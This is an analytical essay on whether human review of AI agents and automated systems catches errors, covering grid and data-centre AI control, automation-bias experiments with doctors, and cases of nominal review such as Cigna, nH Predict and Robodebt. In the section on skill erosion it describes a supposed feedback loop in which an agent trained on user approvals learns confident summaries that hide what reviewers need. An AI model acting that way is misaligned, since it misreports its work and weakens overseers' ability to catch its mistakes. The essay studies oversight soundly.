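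Two German examples show why an agent's permissions matter more than the department that uses it. In a grid-planning pilot described in Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an agent requests missing documents by itself and copies information into the company's planning records, which staff then check. Another agent, built for a grid control room, where mistakes are more dangerous, can only read data.

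That restriction fits the optimists' prediction, but the industry may not see it as permanent. Haufe notes that in 2020 a German engineering society defined six levels of autonomy for grid operation, the last of which is full automation. In the planning pilot, a fixed procedure determines what happens after the agent reads a document. At the next level, the agent would choose what to do and carry it out within set limits, without new approval.

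More ambitious systems are still being researched. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. One of the department's laboratories is working with Amazon on AI that could advise operators during hurricanes or help them decide where to shut off power during wildfires. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* says the partners will test it in the laboratory's control centre, and quotes a researcher who wants it to "augment human oversight".

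### Control on the customer's side

AI already affects the grid without an operator's approval, because it controls some of the equipment that uses electricity. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two kinds of system now coming into use. One automatically adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings, and the other schedules demand for cheaper times of day, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the first kind more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

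As with the shop's $20 refunds, actions too small to check can add up. If 100,000 washing machines that each draw 2 kilowatts start at the same moment, demand jumps by 200 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. The buyers are households, and none of them has a reason to worry about total demand. The grid operator does have a reason, but it doesn't set the machines' permissions.

Interactions between operators can also cause problems. In thousands of simulations, RAND researchers increased the number of grid operators that had AI, and at some point the whole grid's performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand and respond to them. Requiring human approval at any single operator might not prevent this, since each action could look sensible to the person approving it.

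### Official guidance on control of equipment

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Staff can handle a recommendation through the procedure they already use for approving changes. Active control needs more caution, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

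The agencies therefore advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, though they don't rule it out. They are firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most of today's agents, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They expect these models to be used mostly in business offices, perhaps on data copied from the control network, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the machines.

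A water company might apply the advice to an AI system that adjusts how much chlorine goes into the supply.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The AI recommends servicing a pump early | Staff decide through the usual maintenance procedure |
| The AI wants a dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre | It acts alone |
| The AI wants a dose outside that range | It waits for an operator |
| A second sensor disagrees with the one the AI relies on | An operator takes over |
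| The AI stops working or performs badly | The plant returns to its old automatic program or to manual control |

The approval gates in the third and fourth rows depend on physical conditions, so an operator would see few requests while the plant runs normally. The last row describes what CISA calls a failsafe, which may hand control to older software instead of a person. A company that runs infrastructure can therefore distrust AI without wanting people to make more decisions.

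According to the agencies, having operators make regular decisions helps catch errors and also keeps them in practice for an emergency. The review threshold leaves out this second reason. If the chlorine system ran without them for five years and then failed, staff might no longer know how to set the dose by hand. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report that a New York audit of utilities' AI use identified "growing dependency" as a risk, which may be a similar concern.

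The guidance is voluntary. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed it on to water utilities the next day and warned that attackers increasingly target the utilities' control systems. A utility might therefore keep AI away from its pumps for fear of hackers, even if it trusts the AI's judgement. To reduce this risk, CISA recommends sending data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network.

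### How Google handed over its cooling

Google's data centres are a rare publicly documented case of an operator moving from taking an AI's advice to giving it direct control. Google's AI company, DeepMind, built a system to reduce the energy used to cool the servers. At first the system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow them. In 2016, DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40%.

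By 2018, Google had let the system control cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it makes each adjustment:

1. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. It discards settings that it is unsure about or that break limits set by the data centre's operators, then picks the most efficient of the rest.
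4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn the AI off at any time, which returns the cooling to the fixed rules that ran it before. People have moved from deciding on each action (in the loop) to supervising the system (on the loop), and software now checks each action.

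The idea came from the operators, who told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. An adjustment every five minutes means 288 a day, so if each took three minutes to check, a single data centre would need more than 14 hours of checking a day. This account gives the operators' workload as the reason for the change and doesn't mention competition with other companies.

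Gamble and Gao write that Google gave up some possible savings for safety by deliberately keeping the AI within a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% more efficient nine months later. Both figures are below the earlier 40%, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling aren't always comparable, so the difference doesn't measure how much the limits reduced savings.

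Google removed human approval from equipment its business depends on, and it planned to widen the AI's limits as the technology matured. Optimists can point out that Google tried the system as an adviser first, added several layers of protection and accepted smaller savings, which is close to the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Some of the AI's methods, such as using winter weather to make unusually cold water, surprised operators. A cautious reviewer might have rejected that step, wasting energy, but might also have stopped a dangerous one.

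Cooling is also easier to hand over to AI than most infrastructure. The cooling system could switch back to its old rules at any time, and the AI had one measurable goal. Google was both the builder and the buyer, so it understood the system better than a water company would understand a supplier's product.

DeepMind and Google found smaller savings when they tried the approach elsewhere. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials at two outside facilities that saved about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the facilities as a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, and treats the trials as two experiments rather than a lasting rollout. In telecoms, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that the Canadian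 company TELUS has launched a similar system to manage cooling at its network sites. That system controls the temperature around the network equipment but does not run the network.

### What other operators would allow

Eight years after Google's announcement, most data-centre operators would not let AI do the same. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators which decisions they would leave to AI that had been adequately trained on past data. About 600 people answered each year.

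| Decision | Would allow it in 2025 | Would allow it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and prioritise alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Plan maintenance by predicting faults | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment settings, such as cooling | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change how equipment is configured | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

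Far fewer operators would let AI change equipment than analyse alarms, as optimists would predict. But stakes don't fully explain which tasks operators would give to AI, since fewer would let it arrange shifts than control the cooling, even though a bad rota is usually easier to fix than an overheated server room. The changes between the two years are too small and mixed to show that operators are loosening control.

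Data-centre operators have their own financial reason to be careful. Among 77 that had suffered a significant or worse outage, 71% said their most damaging one cost $100,000 or more, and 19% said it cost over $1 million. The EU AI Act's oversight duties didn't yet apply to infrastructure, and CISA's guidance is voluntary, so neither forced operators to answer as they did. Other safety rules and customers' contracts may still influence them.

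A survey of what operators would allow is more useful here than a count of what they have installed, because old equipment can prevent the use of AI regardless of what managers think of it. RAND notes that much of the American grid dates from the 1960s and 1970s. CISA adds that older equipment often lacks standard data formats, that AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks, and that it may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. If a water company replaces its pump controllers every 25 years and the current ones can't take instructions from an AI system, the company will look cautious until the next replacement, even if its managers would let AI control the pumps now.

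Safety certification is harder to classify. It is an outside constraint that slows adoption, but it exists because failures are dangerous, and some operators might insist on similar tests even if certification weren't required. Newly built plants with modern controls could help separate these explanations. If their operators still keep AI to an advisory role, old equipment can't be the reason.

The operators' reluctance may also be temporary. Donnellan and colleagues think it partly reflects reports of AI errors elsewhere, and expect operators' survey answers to change significantly as they gain experience with specialised tools. More than half of those surveyed already had trouble finding qualified staff, which makes human checks harder to provide.

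Public evidence is thin and comes mostly from electricity grids and data centres, so it reveals little about how nuclear plants, water utilities or phone networks use AI. Much of it comes from organisations that run or sell the systems. Basic facts are unclear even in Google's well-known case. Gamble and Gao don't say how often operators took back control, and specialists disagree about what kind of AI Google used. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* calls it reinforcement learning, in which software learns by being rewarded for good results, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as such without a public primary source.

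The gaps may also make the industry look more cautious than it is. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres are reluctant to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. The researchers expect this secrecy to last longest for the most innovative and unorthodox uses, which are probably the ones where AI has the most control.

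## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The optimists' case depends on people catching mistakes. Requiring approval for large refunds protects the online shop only if the supervisor can recognise the wrong ones and refuses them. The audits and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer also depend on someone noticing the mistake. The shop's $250 review threshold is based on the assumption that its supervisor catches 80% of wrong refunds, and that rate may be far too high.

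### Why reviewers miss mistakes

If the supervisor reviews 50 refunds a day and 1% are wrong, she sees a mistake about once every two days, so she comes to expect the agent to be right. If the shop judges her by how many refunds she clears, refusing one also counts against her. She can approve with a click, but to refuse she has to look up the order and write to the customer.

People are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes this kind of extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took more work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to an AI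 more when its output is harder to verify.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. They did this about as often with a time limit as without, but their estimates were less accurate with the limit.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice, as when the supervisor approves a refund that the agent shouldn't have proposed, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

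### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
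|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate.

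In a later pilot study, ten readers assessed 60 mammogram cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a real commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% when using the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cases slightly less closely with the AI. They did better with the AI on healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% when working alone. The AI's missed cancers were more dangerous than its false alarms, and an agent makes the same kind of error when it fails to refer a doubtful payment to a person.

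Language models can make bad advice look well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians answered 48 of those correctly on their own, but only 31 after seeing the AI's answer.

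Most people who gave up a correct answer thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. People who began with a correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no such support, compared with 8 of 23 when they did. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The shop still has reason to worry, because its agent could attach a customer's email that seems to justify a refund but doesn't.

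Reviewers trained to evaluate AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors were right in about 62% of those cases. Every participant had been trained, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped.

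Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the case. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the researchers didn't measure how many of its mistakes the doctors caught.

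Reviewers in these experiments ended up with the right answer in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the testers who reviewed coding commands for Anthropic did worse. These rates may not apply to supervisors approving payments, because diagnosing patients is a different task and the experiments used far more errors than a good system would make. Even so, the shop shouldn't assume a rate of 80% without measuring it.

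### What a weak check is worth

Buyers have less reason to pay for review when reviewers catch fewer mistakes. In the review threshold, L* = c / (p × d), *d* is the share of mistakes caught. If each check costs $2 and 1% of refunds are wrong, lowering *d* from 80% to 20% raises the threshold from $250 to 2 / (0.01 × 0.2), or $1,000. Checking a $900 refund then costs the shop more than it saves.

The shop might do better to pay for a slower check than to stop checking.

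| Check | Cost | Wrong refunds caught | Review threshold | Average gain from checking a $900 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop assumed | $2 | 80% | $250 | $5.20 |
| Rushed | $2 | 20% | $1,000 | A loss of $0.20 |
| Slow | $6 | 80% | $750 | $1.20 |

A manager who knows only that the rushed checks lose money may abolish them, although tripling the time would make them worthwhile.

A more reliable agent can also weaken review. When only 0.1% of refunds are wrong, the supervisor may stop paying attention. If she then catches only 20% of the errors, the threshold is $10,000 instead of $2,500.

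### Approval as cover

A buyer that believes a reviewer will catch mistakes may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes this argument about governments. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask (Green, 2021). In his view, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let the agencies and vendors responsible for those algorithms avoid blame.

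The same could happen at the shop. Suppose it is considering an agent that would pay 100 supplier invoices a month, each for $10,000, and get 1% wrong. The agent would save $5,000 in wages but lose $10,000 on average, so the shop would turn it down. If the shop believes that a supervisor will catch 80% of the mistakes, it expects to lose only $2,000 and goes ahead. If she actually catches 20%, it loses $8,000 on average, which is more than it saves in wages. Without the offer of human review, the shop would have rejected the agent and avoided that loss.

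Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A private company might resist public approval, but it could still test its reviewers before giving an agent more power.

Green says reviewers fail partly for practical reasons. Discussing Google's automated bans on Gmail accounts, he told the Financial Times that the people who oversee such systems have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

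The reviewer may also take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame themselves. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They relied on a misleading indicator, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Journalists at first blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters and that designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

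If a buyer benefits from having someone to blame, it has a reason to keep a reviewer who catches nothing. That reason probably gets stronger as the stakes rise, since a serious accident brings more blame. An outsider could then see buyers requiring more human approval for riskier actions, as optimists predict, even though the approval adds no protection.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

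Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them least prepared when it fails. A supervisor who has spent two years approving an agent's refunds may no longer remember how to investigate one.

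Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because they produce long records of plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers therefore take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that hide what a reviewer needs to know, which would raise approval rates while making oversight worse.

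One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They base their argument on other people's research and report no experiment of their own. The experiments with doctors don't settle the question either, because they measured how doctors responded to bad advice, not whether years of using AI had made them worse at spotting it.

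### Which remedies raise detection

Optimists can reply that buyers should improve review instead of giving up on it. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation.

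The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This supports focusing people's attention where mistakes are most likely. But the doctors got both warnings together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The lights also depend on software, so a mistake that all three models miss would get a green light.

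The evidence for other remedies is weaker:

- **Fewer checks.** Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts, but they missed most of them even early on.
- **Judging first.** Mitchell and colleagues favour having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong.
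- **Experienced reviewers.** Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did in Dratsch and colleagues' study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers. Only nine readers took part.
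- **Monitoring and interrupting.** Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in more of its turns, but Anthropic hasn't shown that they catch a larger share of its mistakes.
- **Explanations.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's decision doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Experience doing the work seems to help reviewers catch errors, so the loss of skill is more worrying. A bank can hire investigators who learned the job before agents arrived, but it will eventually run out of experienced investigators unless new staff also work some cases unaided, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

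### Records that reveal nominal review

The shop could measure *d* directly by slipping 20 wrong refunds into the supervisor's queue each month and blocking any she approves before the money leaves. If she catches four, the best estimate of *d* is 20%. With so few tests, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but that range is narrow enough to rule out 80%. The planted refunds have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because obvious ones would inflate the estimate.

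Planting errors might also keep a reviewer alert, since she would see mistakes more often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or retrain, but they don't show that this helps reviewers catch more errors.

They also propose tracking several other signs of weak review. An auditor or regulator could ask for these records, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

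| Record | Sign that approval is nominal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve most of them | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |
| Time per case | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or is no longer for complex cases | Reviewers have better tools |
| Refusals | They become rarer late in a shift | The later cases are easier |
| Requests for more information | Reviewers ask no more often about a $50,000 payment than a $50 one | The files for large payments are more complete |
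| Second review of approved cases | It finds many mistakes | The second reviewer has information that the first lacked |

Even basic records can rule out careful review. If two reviewers work seven hours each and the log lists 1,680 approved files for that day, they spent an average of 30 seconds per file. If a file takes five minutes to read, they can't have read most of the files.

Refusal rates are the easiest of these records to misread. Freddie Mac's underwriters refused often enough to look vigilant but did no better than chance. Reviewers may also start refusing good actions if managers reward refusals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the monitoring to judge staff performance rather than to improve oversight.

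## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

A buyer has little reason to pay for good reviewers if the mistakes they would catch mostly hurt other people. Suppose the online shop's agent wrongly cancels a wedding order. The customer pays an extra $900 to replace it at short notice, and the shop loses $100 in profit. The shop bears only 10% of the $1,000 total loss.

Let *s* be the share of the harm that falls on the buyer. If L* now stands for the total harm above which a check pays for the buyer, the review threshold becomes

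L* = c / (p × d × s)

The table uses the shop's original figures: a check costs $2, 1% of actions are wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors.

| Share of the harm that the shop bears | Total harm above which the shop gains from checking |
|---|---|
| 100% | $250 |
| 10% | $2,500 |
| 1% | $25,000 |

A $2 check on an order like the wedding one would prevent $8 of harm on average. The shop would bear only 80 cents of that harm, so it wouldn't pay for the check.

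The buyer's share of the loss can also shrink as the stakes rise, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a firm with $5 million in assets does $500 million of damage, it bears at most 1% of the harm, whatever a court orders it to pay. The optimists' case is therefore strongest where a buyer risks its own money, as a bank does when an agent makes payments, and much weaker where the buyer can do great harm to people who can't make it pay.

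### Claims that Cigna's doctors refused in bulk

When a health insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient pays the bill or goes without care. Many American states therefore require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, conducted these reviews.

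Cigna had a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. The software is much simpler than an AI agent, but a buyer of agents might use the same human step. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records, so they couldn't spot a wrong refusal.

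The system made refusing a claim much cheaper. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, small claims became worth refusing. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimating that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Cigna added the test, though its presentation acknowledged that patients might pay more.

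Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose an insurer that pays claims with its own money wrongly refuses $350 claims, 5% of patients appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer pays one claim in 20 and keeps the $350 from each of the other 19, so each wrong refusal saves it $332.50 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. *s* is therefore negative, and no claim is large enough to make checking profitable. The insurer would lose money on wrong refusals only if each successful appeal cost it more than $6,650 on top of the claim.

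Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't prevent anyone from getting care.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Cigna argued that it had followed its health plans' rules because its doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He wrote that the plan's wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is an unusually direct legal rejection of review in name only, but not a finding that Cigna did what the patients allege. At that stage, Drozd was deciding only whether claims were plausible enough to proceed,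 and he dismissed several other claims.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the court filing *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Few people would sue over a $350 bill, so a class action may be the only way to make the insurer bear small losses.

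### The dispute over nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns larger sums. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that provides older Americans with their public Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs say that coverage denials left them with costs of up to $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

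The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the software's projections, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, employees were allowed to disagree with the software but had a personal reason not to.

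UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it. UnitedHealth says the directors don't rely on nH Predict when they refuse care, but the coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. So even by the company's account, the software can influence when a doctor considers ending a patient's cover.

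According to the complaint, about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts have presented the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but results from such a small share of patients can't establish the error rate for the rest. The 0.2% may not be specific to nH Predict either, since PBS reports the same appeal rate in federal data on 49 million claims that insurers denied in 2021.

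*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 organisations that run Medicare Advantage plans. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of refusals, and the organisations reversed 95% of those they reconsidered on appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals, while nobody re-examined the other 820. Some reversals may have followed new evidence, but the high rate led the inspector general to conclude that some patients had initially been refused necessary care.

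Insurers that used naviHealth reversed 97% of the refusals that patients challenged. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the nH Predict software for admission requests in May 2023. If that is right, the reversals aren't evidence against the software. Physicians made those refusals without it, and its absence didn't change who bears the loss when a refusal is wrong.

Patients seem somewhat more likely to fight a refusal when the care is expensive. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports an appeal rate of about 12% for all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023, while the inspector general puts the rate for nursing admissions at 18%. Patients therefore challenge a larger share of an insurer's most harmful mistakes, but most still don't appeal.

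In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the company had stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth may have to pay because it promised human review, which gives other insurers a reason to promise less of it.

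A further ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors and how much it expected to save by acquiring naviHealth. The order did not decide whether the software makes coverage decisions. It cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show which of them caused it. Georgetown Law's list of major filings in the case, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no decision on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

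### Debts that governments raised by computer

Governments have made similar mistakes without pressure from competitors. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26, according to the Australian Computer Society's publication ACS. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

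Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

The scheme relied solely on this data-matching and lacked human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The main safeguard, the chance to object, was a poor one. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that Centrelink, the welfare agency, refused to review debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements. Some people had moved and didn't know they had a debt, while others were too ill or distressed to reply.

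The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). Until then, it had gained money from each wrong debt that someone paid. LSJ, a legal journal, reports that one department warned another in early 2015 that averaging would need a change in the law, so officials had reason to doubt the scheme from the start.

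From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used its MiDAS computer system, with human involvement in some cases, to accuse recipients of unemployment benefits of fraud. The state demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount. Its unemployment agency later reviewed the decisions. An early check of about 22,000 made by the computer alone found that 93% were wrong. The full review found errors in 85% of about 40,000 computer-only decisions and 44% of about 22,600 in which a person had taken some part.

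Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Staff still accepted thousands of false accusations. MiDAS sent many questions to online accounts that people no longer used, then treated the lack of a reply as a sign of guilt, so an employee who opened the file might see only that the system had flagged the person, with no reply. Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. By then, some of the accused had waited seven years or more.

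### Courts, contracts and insurance

Courts can return the loss to an agent's buyer sooner when the buyer's responsibility is clear. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

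The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The legal principle matters more than the sum, but a buyer deciding how much to check an agent's work will consider how much it is likely to owe. If one in 20 customers harmed by a chatbot makes a claim and recovers the full loss, the company bears only 5% of the harm. To give the company a full incentive to check, the law would have to award claimants 20 times their loss or make it much easier for the other 19 to claim.

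An American case may shift some of the loss to software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024, a federal judge allowed him to sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' legal agent. He hasn't proved discrimination. If vendors become liable for such decisions, they will have more reason to build in human checks, but employers who buy the software may feel less need to add their own.

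For now, vendors' contracts tend to leave most of the loss with the buyer, commonly by limiting what the vendor owes to about a year's fees. If the shop pays $12,000 a year for its agent under such a contract and the agent sends $200,000 to a thief, the shop could recover at most $12,000, even if the vendor was at fault. It would bear at least 94% of the loss, which is a strong reason to keep the agent away from suppliers' bank details. By contrast, the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR accepted liability in place of the clinics.

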